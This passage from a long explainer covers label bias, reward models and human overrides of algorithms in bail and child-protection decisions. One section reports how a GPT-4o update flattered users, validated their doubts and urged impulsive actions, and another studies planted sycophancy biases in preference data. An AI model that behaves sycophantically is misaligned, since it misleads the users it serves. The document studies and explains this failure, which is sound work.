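The labels for class B would have become nearly useless, but a company that looked only at the bottom row would conclude that paying for seven labels had cut misses by almost two-thirds.

Whether a second look helps depends on why people missed the target. *Errors in visual search* reports that misses of clearly visible targets may be almost entirely due to chance, in which case a second person would often catch them. People miss hard-to-see targets more consistently, which may be one reason studies of paired searchers disagree. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites one study in which a second searcher reduced the prevalence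 effect and another in which a second searcher did not. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and others tried, including pairing searchers and forcing slower responses. Only bursts of trials with frequent targets and feedback helped, and they also raised false alarms. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007), however, found that people answer faster when targets are rare, and that many of the resulting misses go away if people can correct their answers.

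### A field experiment on the labelling process

In their second study, Epping and colleagues tried to change the bias at its source. They recruited 290 people through DiagnosUs, a platform where users compete to label medical images, with a top prize of $30 per contest. Blasts made up 20% of the images that needed labels. A third of the images each person saw came from a separate set with known answers, and participants got feedback only on those. Across the four conditions, blasts made up either 20% or 50% of the feedback images, and participants gave either a yes-or-no answer or a probability on a slider.

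As expected, participants who saw balanced feedback, with 50% blasts, missed fewer of the blasts among the other images and raised more false alarms, even though the images to be labelled had not changed. Their errors were therefore split much more evenly between the two kinds. Whether that trade is worth making depends on how harmful each kind of error is.

The other remedies mattered most when only 20% of the feedback images were blasts. Here the researchers pooled nine answers per image, using the share of "yes" votes or the average probability, and counted a result above 50% as a blast:

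| Answers, with 20% blasts in the feedback | Missed by individuals | Missed after pooling nine people |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | about 35–40% | 28% |
| Probability | about 35–40% | much lower than for yes or no |
| Probability, recalibrated for each person | 58% | about 55% |
| The same, recalibrated again after pooling | not applicable | about 9% |

Probabilities helped because they show how unsure each person was. Five "no" votes outweigh four "yes" votes, but if the same five people put the chance of "yes" at 40% and the other four put it at 90%, the average is 62%.

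Recalibration adjusts stated probabilities to match how often the person or the crowd turned out to be right on the feedback images. The researchers used the formula

ln(f / (1 − f)) = α × ln(p / (1 − p)) + β

where p is the stated probability and f the corrected one. The parameter α stretches or compresses the answers, and β shifts them all up or down. With α = 1 and β = 1, for instance, a stated 35% becomes 59%, which turns a miss into a hit.

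Recalibrating each person separately raised individuals' miss rate to 58% and lowered their false alarm rate from 10–15% to about 3%. Epping and colleagues suggest that the method can overcorrect when targets are rare, and that each person saw too few feedback images for a stable estimate. A simpler reason to expect this result is that someone who is often unsure, and who sees blasts only 20% of the time, should rarely give a probability above 50%. An estimate of 40% is a useful warning, but under a 50% cut-off it counts as a miss if the cell is a blast.

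Averaging such answers wastes evidence. Suppose three people look at an image independently, and each correctly concludes from what they noticed that it has a 40% chance of being a blast. Each has found evidence that raises the odds from 1:4 to 2:3, a factor of 8/3. Combining their evidence gives odds of about 4.7:1, or a probability of 83%, but averaging their answers still gives 40%. The same pattern appeared in the data, where roughly three-quarters of the images with a pooled probability between 29% and 43% were blasts. Recalibrating the pooled answers moved many of these images above 50%, which cut misses to 9% and left false alarms at around 3%.

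#### What the image models learned

The team then trained image classifiers on each set of labels and tested them against the true answers on held-out images. The models mostly ranked in the same order as their labels. Among models trained on labels from the 20% feedback condition, those that used the twice-recalibrated labels had the lowest miss rate. Balanced feedback also led to models with fewer misses. All the models were less well calibrated than the labels they learned from, so a model's probabilities still need checking after the labels are fixed.

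With yes-or-no labels and 20% feedback, the models missed 24% of blasts, compared with 28% for the labels. A model can do better than its labels if labellers make their mistakes at random. If they miss 28% of blasts regardless of how the blasts look, a model that learns the pattern will give blast-like images a score of about 72% and flag them all. The models improved on the labels by only four points, which suggests that labellers mostly missed the same kinds of blast, although the models will also have made other errors.

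These results come from a preprint on one task, and two of its six authors, including the lead, are affiliated with Centaur Labs, the labelling company. The 20% prevalence is also far above the 0.1% of class B. The large gain from recalibrating the pooled answers is plausible because the mechanism is well understood, but the 9% figure needs independent replication, preferably with a much rarer target.

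This kind of feedback also requires a stock of confirmed targets. The feedback set contained 116 distinct blasts, but an operator may have few confirmed class B events or may not know that class B exists. Mixing known class A events into the review queue instead would probably do little to help reviewers find B events. When Becker and colleagues scattered known targets through a search task in which 10% of the displays held a target, people found more of the remaining targets. In a follow-up with two kinds of target, the benefit for each kind depended on how often that kind had appeared among the known targets.

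### How ratings become a reward

Chat assistants learn partly from people's preferences, for which there is often no true answer to check against. In the usual set-up, a rater sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. Developers then fit a reward model, a separate model that gives every answer a score r. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, set out the standard method, which assumes that a rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2 with probability

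σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The loss on one comparison is −ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), so training pushes the chosen answer's score above the rejected one's. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the assistant to give higher-scoring answers more often.

A minority view can disappear when an assistant is trained to maximise a reward model's score. Suppose 70% of raters prefer a reassuring answer to a question and 30% prefer a blunt one. The reward model's average loss is lowest when it scores the reassuring answer ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 higher. That gap accurately reflects the split, but an assistant trained only to maximise the score will give the reassuring answer every time. Adding more raters would make the estimate of the gap more precise but would not change which answer the assistant gives.

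Eckman (2025) recommends recruiting diverse labellers and weighting their labels to match the population, because who labels the data affects the labels. This helps when raters differ from users, but if the users themselves are split 70 to 30, the weighted data still produce a single preferred answer. In a statement reproduced on Longterm Wiki, OpenAI acknowledged that with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, "a single default can't capture every preference".

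A similar problem affects situations that are rarely rated. Suppose raters picked the more agreeable answer in 700 of 1,000 comparisons from everyday requests, but in only one of ten from users in a crisis. A reward model that treats all requests alike is trained on 701 wins for the agreeable answer out of 1,010, and gives it a lead of 0.82 even in a crisis. A reward model that can tell the situations apart could learn to prefer the other answer in a crisis, but it would have only ten comparisons to learn from, which puts crises in the same position as class B.

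If raters even slightly prefer agreeable answers, they can produce a flattering assistant. When they pick the more agreeable answer 55% of the time, its score is 0.2 higher, and reinforcement learning will favour agreement wherever nothing else in the score outweighs it. The assistant then tells users what they want to hear, even when it is wrong or harmful. Researchers call this sycophancy.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

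OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes such a failure in unusual detail. On 25 April 2025, the company finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By 27 April OpenAI had noticed the problem and changed the model's system prompt. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

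The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also believes user feedback probably amplified the shift, because that feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers. OpenAI wrote in its first statement, reposted on its forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

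OpenAI's standard evaluations before the launch looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of the evaluations used to decide on a release measured it. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and launched the new version, which it later called the wrong decision.

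The trial with users was a poor check on this fault because it relied on much the same evidence as the training. If people tend to give a thumbs-up to responses that agree with them, a more agreeable model will also get more thumbs-ups in a trial. The testers' impressions were statistically weaker evidence, but they came from a different source.

OpenAI documented the failure of its tests better than the cause of the sycophancy. It described its explanation as an early assessment and published no comparison of the update with and without the thumbs signal. It also gave no rates, such as how often the model endorsed a harmful plan before and after the update, so outsiders can't work out how large the change was or which users it affected most. The company promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the user metrics look good.

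### Tracing biased feedback to individual ratings

If developers suspect that a taste for flattery has entered their reward model, they can try to find the ratings responsible. Min and colleagues did this with influence functions, which estimate how a model's loss on a chosen test set would change if one training example counted slightly more. For a comparison d, the influence is

I(d) = −∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(d)

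Here ∇ℓ(d) describes how the loss on that comparison changes with the model's parameters, and ∇L(test) does the same for the test set. H⁻¹ corrects for the curvature of the training loss. A positive result means giving the comparison more weight would make the model do worse on the test set. Exact values are impractical to compute for large models, so the team used an approximation and compressed the data stored for each comparison from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes.

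The researchers first planted biases in 15,000 comparisons of answers from a public Anthropic dataset. In one version they reversed 6.56% of the labels to favour longer answers, and in another 4.17% to favour sycophantic ones. The test sets contained comparisons in which the preferred answer was concise or free of flattery. Ranking the training comparisons by influence found the planted labels with an AUC of 0.80 for length and 0.71 for sycophancy, compared with about 0.6 for other scoring methods. Sycophancy was harder to detect, probably because it depends on what the user believes, whereas length can be measured by counting words.

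The team then applied the method to the original labels, with the test set of concise answers. People checked the 100 comparisons that the method ranked as most harmful and 100 drawn at random:

| | Wrong label | Correct label | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked most harmful | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| Drawn at random | 13 | 69 | 18 |

A team with time to recheck only 100 ratings would find more than three times as many errors by starting with the ranked ones than by choosing at random. The 47% applies only to the ranked ratings, so the 13% from the random sample is the better estimate for the whole dataset. It also includes mistakes unrelated to length. Deleting everything the method flags would be a bad idea because it would remove the 38 correct labels too.

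Min and colleagues also used influence scores to correct a simulated non-expert labeller, who weighed qualities such as correctness and verbosity differently from an expert. Adjusting the labeller's weights raised agreement with the expert by 15.8%. The simulation assumed that the two agreed on how correct each answer was, but real labellers may disagree about that too.

The method needs little expert data, since test sets of 50 comparisons were enough to detect the planted biases. However, the test set has to resemble the training data, and the AUC fell to 0.62 when the test set came from a different source. Each test set also has to target a particular bias. OpenAI's staff already had sycophancy in mind before the April update and could have assembled 50 suitable examples. Developers who have not thought of a bias would not know which examples to collect.

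## When people override an AI system, and how accurate they are

In the running example, reviewers can override the model by dismissing any of its 5,000 flags. Developers who retrain on the log treat each dismissal as a correction. Whether they should depends on why the reviewer disagreed with the model.

A fraud reviewer who overrides the model may have private information, meaning facts the model never received, such as a phone call in which the customer confirmed the payment. She may have a different goal: she might care only about large losses, while the model counts every fraud equally. She may be mistaken. Or she may be prejudiced, and clear payments from one group of customers more readily than identical payments from another.

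Suppose four reviewers each receive 1,000 flags with the same mix as the whole queue, 365 harmful events and 635 harmless ones. Each dismisses 200 flags, for a different reason. In this example, payment size and customer group are unrelated to whether an event is harmful.

| Reason for the overrides | Override rate | Harmless events dismissed | Harmful events dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private information from phone calls | 20% | 190 | 10 |
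| Different goal: ignores small payments | 20% | 127 | 73 |
| Error: dismisses flags at random | 20% | 127 | 73 |
| Prejudice: clears one group of customers | 20% | 127 | 73 |

All four reviewers override the system at the same rate. A manager who learned the true outcomes could identify the reviewer with private information, but could not tell the other three apart. To do that, the manager would also have to know how much money the missed frauds involved and which customers had committed them.

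### Comparing judges with an algorithm at the same release rate

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) is the most thorough attempt to measure the accuracy of overrides. It studies bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic city, where judges decide whether defendants wait for trial at home or in jail. The law gives these judges the narrow aim of releasing most defendants while keeping misconduct low, where misconduct means a missed court date or a new arrest. An algorithm adds up points for facts such as age and prior convictions, and recommends release or detention. The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020.

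The judges overrode 18% of the algorithm's recommendations, including 12% of those to release and 54% of those to detain. Because the algorithm recommended detention in only about 16% of cases, the harsh and lenient overrides nearly cancelled out. The judges released 83% of defendants and the algorithm would have released about 84%, so the overrides mostly changed which defendants went to jail.

Comparing misconduct rates directly would be unfair to lenient judges, since someone who releases more people will usually release riskier ones. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate:

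ΔM = M(judge) − M(algorithm at the same release rate)

M is the share of released defendants who commit misconduct. If a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants and 13 of those released commit misconduct, M is 16.25%. If the algorithm ranked the same 100 people by risk and released the 80 safest, perhaps 11 of them would commit misconduct, and M would be 13.75%. ΔM, the difference between the two rates, is 2.5 percentage points, so the judge has chosen less accurately than the algorithm. A judge who is stricter than the algorithm's designers but ranks defendants in the same order as the algorithm has a ΔM of zero, however often she overrides it. Disagreeing with the designers about how many people to release therefore doesn't raise a judge's ΔM.

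The algorithm's 80 safest defendants will include some whom the judge jailed, and nobody can observe what they would have done if released. This is known as the selective labels problem. The share of judges who do worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0%, if all the jailed defendants would have committed misconduct, to 98%, if none would have.

Angelova and colleagues solved this problem by using judges' rotating shifts. Among defendants arrested at the same time and place, chance largely determines who gets which judge, so each judge sees a similar mix of people. If one judge released everybody with a low risk score, the misconduct rate among her low-scoring defendants would be a good estimate of the rate for all low-scoring defendants, including those her colleagues jailed.

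Few judges release everyone, so the researchers extrapolated. For defendants below a given score, they plotted each judge's misconduct rate against her release rate, fitted a straight line, and read off its value at a release rate of 100%. This gave a misconduct rate of 13.8% for everyone the algorithm recommended releasing and 14.7% for all defendants. They repeated this at other scores to get the algorithm's misconduct rate at every release rate in the data. The lower scores required little extrapolation, because at least one judge usually released everyone below them.

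### How the judges did

| Result | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in misconduct compared with the algorithm | 2.4 points | 0.5 |
| Judges who did worse than the algorithm | 90% | 6.1 |
| Judges who did worse than releasing people at random | 69% | 14.1 |

The remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. The 2.4 points amount to a 15% increase over the average misconduct rate. These estimates come from the 2023 working paper. In the abstract of the journal version, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) repeat the 90% and 10% figures and again report that most judges' overrides were no better than random.

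If a judge chose at random whom to release, the misconduct rate among those defendants would be about 14.7% at any release rate, because they would be a cross-section of all defendants. The actual rate among released defendants was 15.9%. Since the judges released 83% of defendants, this implies that the people they jailed would have had a misconduct rate of only about 9%.

However, the 9% is sensitive to error in the estimated rate for all defendants. If the true rate were 15.7%, one standard error above the estimate, the implied rate for the jailed defendants would be nearly 15%. The same uncertainty affects the 69%, which has a rough 95% confidence interval of 42% to 97%.

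The 90% figure is more robust. It fell only to 87% when the researchers extrapolated no further than the most lenient judge and assumed the most favourable case for the judges beyond that. It rose to 95% when they replaced the city's simple points system with a machine-learning model. The estimates for individual judges are too noisy to rank the judges reliably, but luck doesn't explain the overall pattern. Judges who did badly in the first half of their cases tended to do badly in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after adjusting for statistical noise.

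The result doesn't seem to be explained by judges caring more about violent crime than about missed court dates. When Angelova and colleagues weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. The less accurate judges also didn't seem to be giving up accuracy for racial fairness, since the more accurate judges tended to be fairer. About a third of all judges produced smaller racial gaps in release than the algorithm among defendants with the same potential for misconduct.

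### What the accurate judges did differently

Accurate and inaccurate judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, so nobody could have used override rates to tell the two groups apart. Both groups also overrode it at similar risk scores and for defendants who looked similar on the facts the algorithm used.

To find out how the accurate and inaccurate judges differed, the researchers trained a model to imitate each group's decisions using only the facts available to the algorithm. The two imitations performed almost equally well, and slightly worse than the algorithm. The accurate judges did better than their imitation, which suggests that they made good use of information the algorithm lacked. The inaccurate judges did worse than their imitation, and the misconduct rate under their decisions was 3.5 percentage points above the algorithm's. Their predictable habits accounted for only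 about 1 point of that gap, even when the imitation also had the additional facts in their case reports, and the rest looks like inconsistency.

In the case reports, inaccurate judges were more reluctant than accurate ones to release defendants who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. They were more willing to release defendants with aggravating factors, such as a threat to a witness, although these did predict misconduct. Among the 28 judges who answered a survey, the accurate ones gave more weight to mental health, addiction and financial resources, and the inaccurate ones to race. The survey is small, but it suggests that some inaccurate overrides involved prejudice as well as error.

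#### Overreaction to a shocking case

Recent events also affected the judges. Angelova and colleagues studied judges who had just heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime, such as murder or rape, while on pretrial release. A different judge had usually released that person, so the case provided little information about the next defendants. The judges' release rate still fell by an average of 5.4 percentage points over the following four shifts, returning to normal by the fourth.

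The additional people detained were mainly those the algorithm rated as low risk. Release rates dropped by 10 percentage points for non-white defendants and by a statistically insignificant 0.7 points for white defendants. Misconduct among released defendants barely changed, as one would expect if the judges had learned nothing useful. However, the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate improvement.

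Inaccurate judges reacted strongly (a fall of 5.6 points) and accurate judges did not (a rise of 0.2). Each estimate has a standard error of 2.2, so the difference between the groups falls just short of conventional statistical significance. The racial difference is clearer, and it also shows how hard it can be to separate error from prejudice, because the same overreaction was an error about risk in general and affected almost only one group.

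### Overrides of scores that were wrong

The bail study measures overrides of an algorithm that was working as intended. A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers study what people do when a system malfunctions. Workers on the county's child protection hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a risk score from 1 to 20, summarising hundreds of items in public records. It later emerged that database queries had wrongly returned zeros for some of these items, so workers sometimes saw a different score from the one the model should have produced.

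De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used data on 11,802 reports to recalculate the correct scores and compare them with the workers' decisions. The workers clearly paid attention to the tool. They investigated about 45% of all reports both before and after its introduction, but the share of the highest-risk reports they investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

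The workers didn't follow the score blindly, though. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and around 30% of the others. The investigators who then visited the families made their own decisions, and they opened a case for more than half of the underestimated group and 15% of the rest. For reports that should have been in the highest-risk group, the displayed score made almost no difference to the workers' decisions, even when it was more than 12 points too low.

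Some displayed scores made an investigation "mandatory", and workers could decline it only with a supervisor's approval. They declined 34% of these investigations overall, and 43% of those labelled mandatory only because of the fault. Overrides in this office were therefore informative about where the system had gone wrong.

Workers were much better at correcting scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Outside the highest range, they investigated overestimated reports about as often as correctly scored ones. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study that found a different imbalance in Maryland sentencing, where judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too high but followed mistakenly low ones for violent offences. When people catch errors in only one direction, the remaining errors are all in the other direction, so a system whose original mistakes were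 evenly balanced can end up with a blind spot.

The Allegheny workers also had unusually good conditions for spotting mistakes. They heard the allegation, which the score did not reflect, and they could look up the correct records. They had also learned the job before the score existed, and newer staff may depend on it more. A wrong number on a screen is easier to catch than a true blind spot. If class B events look harmless in the bank's records, a reviewer has nothing to check the model against.

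### A field experiment with and without the algorithm

Allegheny's fault was an accident, but a county in Colorado ran a randomised trial of a similar tool. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) covers 4,681 children whose families were reported to child protection services between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five workers discussed each report and decided whether to investigate. For about half of the households, chosen at random, the teams could also see a score from 1 to 20 that summarised the family's history, and they recorded it in at least 73% of the cases where it was available. The algorithm had no access to the new allegation, which the team had just heard read aloud.

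Children in the group with scores later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries (about 0.13 per child, compared with 0.17), though the difference was just short of statistical significance at the usual 5% level (p = 0.068). Their score on a combined index of six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment was 0.05 standard deviations lower, a barely significant difference (p = 0.046).

The teams achieved this without investigating more families or following the scores. With or without the tool, how often they investigated a family had almost no relation to its score. An auditor who counted departures from the scores as overrides would have found many and might have concluded that the tool had failed. The discussion notes suggest that the tool worked by saving teams from searching through a family's past, which let them concentrate on what had changed.

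The trial is less conclusive about disparities. Without the tool, Black, Hispanic, female and low-income children had worse scores on the harm index than other children. With it, these gaps narrowed by an estimated 50% to 80%, but none of the reductions was statistically distinguishable from zero. Among control-group children with below-median risk scores, Black children were 60 percentage points more likely than other children to face an investigation. Access to the tool largely removed that gap. But the trial included only 170 Black children, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23.

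This trial compared workers who had the tool with workers who didn't, so it doesn't show whether human oversight makes an algorithm fairer. Testing that directly would have required a group in which the algorithm decided alone, which was legally and practically impossible. Grimon and Mills estimated that comparison with simulations, which suggest that workers with the tool would outperform the algorithm alone, in part by investigating Hispanic and low-income families less disproportionately. The simulations are weaker evidence than the trial because they need assumptions about what would have happened to children whom nobody investigated.

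The results don't contradict the bail study. Angelova and colleagues compared people using an algorithm with the algorithm alone, while the trial compared people with and without one. Staff in a single office could make better decisions with a tool than without it, but still do worse than the tool alone. The two groups also had different information. The bail judges generally decided from a written report before a hearing lasting less than five minutes, whereas the Colorado teams had a new allegation and each other's opinions.

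### When people override too little

Reviewers can also fail by accepting wrong recommendations. In automation bias, a person follows a system despite available information showing that it is wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues distinguish errors of omission, where someone overlooks a problem because the system didn't flag it, from errors of commission, where someone acts on a faulty recommendation. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to disregard a system after seeing it make mistakes.

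People sometimes rely too much on automated advice (automation bias) and sometimes too little (algorithm aversion), and the task seems to affect which dominates. Researchers have mostly studied automation bias in diagnostic work, such as monitoring cockpit instruments or reading medical images, and algorithm aversion in forecasts of what people will do. Time pressure and complex tasks may increase overreliance. People are not averse to algorithms by default. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports six experiments in which lay people relied more on advice when they believed it came from an algorithm.

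People who monitor an AI system may help least when its errors are largest. In an online experiment, Sele and Chugunova (2024, *Putting a human in the loop*) let some participants adjust the predictions they received. These participants were less likely to intervene on the least accurate predictions. The cases that were hard for the algorithm may have been hard for the participants too, so they had no reason to object. If so, a reviewer would help least on classes like B, where the model needs the most help.

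#### Recommendations that shift judges

People who accept an AI system's recommendation don't always agree with it, as a change in Kentucky's bail rules shows. Judges could already see whether an algorithm rated a defendant's risk as low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new policy added a recommendation not to set money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. The method for calculating risk stayed the same, so the recommendation gave judges no new information about the defendant.

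Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that lenient decisions rose by about 50% for defendants with a lenient recommendation, relative to high-risk defendants, who received no such recommendation. The increase was around 40% for defendants just below the high-risk cut-off.

The policy also required judges to consider the risk level, which some may have ignored before. To allow for this, Albright looked at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the risk level changes but the recommendation does not. She compared the jump in decisions at that boundary before and after the policy, and estimated that judges had already used the risk level in about 80% of cases. That leaves a 30–40% increase in lenient decisions due to the recommendation itself for defendants near the high-risk cut-off. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points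 for people with minor charges and no risk factors, whose low risk must already have been obvious.

Her explanation is that a recommendation protects the judge, because if a released defendant commits a crime, some of the blame goes to whoever designed the recommendation. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before a contested election. The judges returned to their usual behaviour soon afterwards, and misconduct changed little. Fear of blame could also explain this temporary change. A reviewer at a bank who fears blame for a missed fraud may likewise accept flags she believes are wrong.

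Uneven acceptance can also create disparities. An earlier draft, Albright (2023), reported that Kentucky's recommendations widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores, because some judges followed the recommendations more than others. The abstract of the 2025 draft doesn't repeat this claim, but the mechanism is plausible. If judges in mostly white counties follow lenient recommendations more often, white defendants will benefit more even if every judge treats Black and white defendants alike.

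#### The limits of mandatory oversight

Lawmakers often respond to worries about automated decisions by requiring that a person be able to overrule the system. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that people generally cannot do what such policies expect of them, so the policies may make a flawed system look safe and encourage its use. He proposes that agencies show evidence that a form of oversight works before relying on it. In the bail results, nine out of ten judges made the outcome worse, which supports his argument. The Allegheny results suggest that some forms of oversight would meet his requirement.

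Even excellent reviewers can correct only what reaches them, so the 80 class B events that the model doesn't flag would still get through. Any harmful event that they wrongly dismiss would get through too.

### Telling information from bias

The bail method can be applied to the running example. The reviewer who called customers dismissed 200 flags, 10 of them for harmful events. Her dismissals can be compared with the 200 flags that the model scored lowest. If 30 of those were for harmful events, her choices were more accurate than the model's ranking. The reviewers who dismissed 73 harmful events did much worse than the model. This comparison requires someone to find out what happened to the dismissed events, and it is fair only if the reviewers receive similar cases.

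Without such a check, the best clue is what the reviewer could know. Overrides are more likely to be informative if she sees relevant facts that the model lacks, as the Allegheny workers did, and if independent evidence later supports her decisions. They are more likely to reflect bias if they cluster after a shocking case, mostly go in one direction, or differ between groups of people with the same score. None of these patterns proves bias, because overrides of a model that consistently underestimates one kind of risk should go in one direction, and a reviewer may know something relevant about one group.

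An accurate reviewer can also have a blind spot. The 1,000 flags in her queue include 361 class A events and 4 class B events. Suppose that 8 of the 10 harmful events she dismissed were from class A and 2 were from class B, a split that the prevalence effect might produce. She would have dismissed about 2% of the class A events in her queue and half of the class B events, yet she would still rate as excellent in the comparison with the model's ranking. If reviewers like her handled all 5,000 flags, they would clear 950 harmless events, but the miss rate for class B would rise from 80% to 90%. Each queue has only four class B events a month, so she and her manager probably wouldn't notice the problem.

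## What the override log leaves out and how to audit it

If a reviewer wrongly dismisses half the class B events in her queue, the override log doesn't reveal her mistakes, because it records each one as a corrected false alarm. The log also doesn't show that the 80 class B events the model failed to flag were harmful, because nobody looked at them.

Both gaps are cases of the selective labels problem, in which an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone learns. The same problem complicated the bail study. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named it in *The Selective Labels Problem*.

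### Verification bias and the missing misses

Medical statisticians had long studied a version of this under the name verification bias. Doctors mostly give the definitive test to patients whose first test looked bad, so the first test's mistakes on everyone else stay hidden. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give a hypothetical example with 500 patients who have a scan for cancer:

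| Scan | Patients | Had a biopsy | Cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 |

Among the patients who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. The usual correction extends the biopsy findings to all patients with the same scan result. Biopsies found cancer in 50 of 75 patients with abnormal scans, which scales to about 67 of all 100. They found cancer in 5 of 40 patients with normal scans, which scales to 50 of all 400. By this estimate, the scan detected 67 of 117 cancers, or 57%.

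This correction needs some biopsies in the bottom row. In the running example that row is empty, because nobody reviews any of the 95,000 unflagged events. The log therefore gives a distorted picture of what harmful events look like:

| | All events | Log, if reviewers make no mistakes | Log, if they dismiss half of the flagged B events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful events | 2,000 | 1,825 | 1,815 |
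| Class B events | 100 | 20 | 10 |
| Class B share | 5% | 1.1% | 0.55% |

Anyone who judged the importance of class B from the last column would underestimate its share of the harm by a factor of nine.

The log distorts miss rates more. The model flagged every harmful event that the reviewers confirmed, so its miss rate computed from the log is 0% for both classes. In practice, some misses come to light in other ways. If victims report 20 of the events that got through, 18 from class A and 2 from class B, the log gives a miss rate of 1.1% overall (20 of 1,835) and 17% for class B (2 of 12). The true rates for the model and reviewers together are 9.25% overall and 90% for class B. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) warns that an operator that gives such figures to a regulator may overstate its accuracy in the cases that matter most.

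Some numbers in the log are sound. The share of flagged items that are harmful is 36.3% in the log and 36.5% in reality, and the small difference comes only from reviewers' mistakes. Alonzo explains in the statistics journal REVSTAT that this kind of figure has no verification bias if who gets checked depends only on the test result. It measures how many of our flags are right, which is easy to mistake for how much of the harm we catch.

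The overrides also only change flagged events to "harmless". Reviewers never see unflagged events, so they can't change any of those to "harmful". A month's log contains 3,185 overrides, 10 of which wrongly dismissed B events, and no corrections of missed events.

People learn from the same incomplete record. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) describes a theoretical model by de Véricourt and Gurkan in which a person learns the truth only when she acts, such as a doctor deciding whether to take a biopsy. Even if she reasons perfectly, she may never find out how good the machine's advice is, and may keep overruling some of it indefinitely.

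### Unconfirmed does not mean harmless

Developers can fill the gap by treating every unconfirmed event as harmless. *Fraud Detection via Bayesian Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Gaussian Processes and Multilayer Networks* (2026) rejects this, since an unconfirmed case may be innocent, may never have had an audit, or may have had one that missed the fraud. Its model instead assumes that auditors fail to record a true fraud with some probability η, the same for every fraud:

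P(confirmed) = (1 − η) × P(fraud)

Using a single η for all classes undercounts events in a blind spot. In the running example, the overall η is 8.75% if reviewers make no mistakes. Dividing the 20 confirmed B events by 0.9125 gives an estimate of 22, but there are actually 100. A correct estimate would need a separate η for class B, which the log does not provide.

Treating unconfirmed events as harmless also penalises better models. If a new version flags 60 of the 80 missed B events, a test against the old log counts them as 60 false alarms. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) reports a real case. A fraud detector flagged 385 users who had no fraud label at the time, so a test that day would have counted all of them as false alarms. The researchers drew 20 of these users at random and looked them up about 15 months later. The platform had deactivated all 20 accounts, and the case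 notes pointed to payment fraud. This implies, with 95% confidence, that at least 86% of the 385 had the same outcome.

*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the same asymmetry at a microlending company that D'Amour advised as a student. When an officer had approved a loan that the model would have refused, the repayment record showed who was right. But loans that officers had refused had no repayment record, so there was no such check on the ones the model would have approved. Likewise, if a new version of the model flags 1,000 events that the old one let through, the log alone can't show how many of them, if any, were harmful.

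### How selective testing can reverse a model's ranking

A model trained only on labelled cases can rank unlabelled cases worse than chance. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained three models on electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity, from emergency patients who had undergone catheterisation, an invasive examination of the heart's arteries. The models predicted which of these patients would then get a stent or a bypass, with AUCs between 0.740 and 0.770. The team also checked the same scores against major cardiac events within 30 days among untested patients. There the AUCs were between 0.381 and 0.478, below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

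Their explanation starts from the fact that some heart disease doesn't show on an ECG. A doctor will send a patient with a normal ECG for catheterisation only if something else looks alarming, such as the symptoms or a blood test. For patients with the same ECG,

odds of hidden disease if tested = odds of hidden disease overall × a / b

where a is the share of patients with hidden disease whom doctors test, and b is the share of patients without it whom they test.

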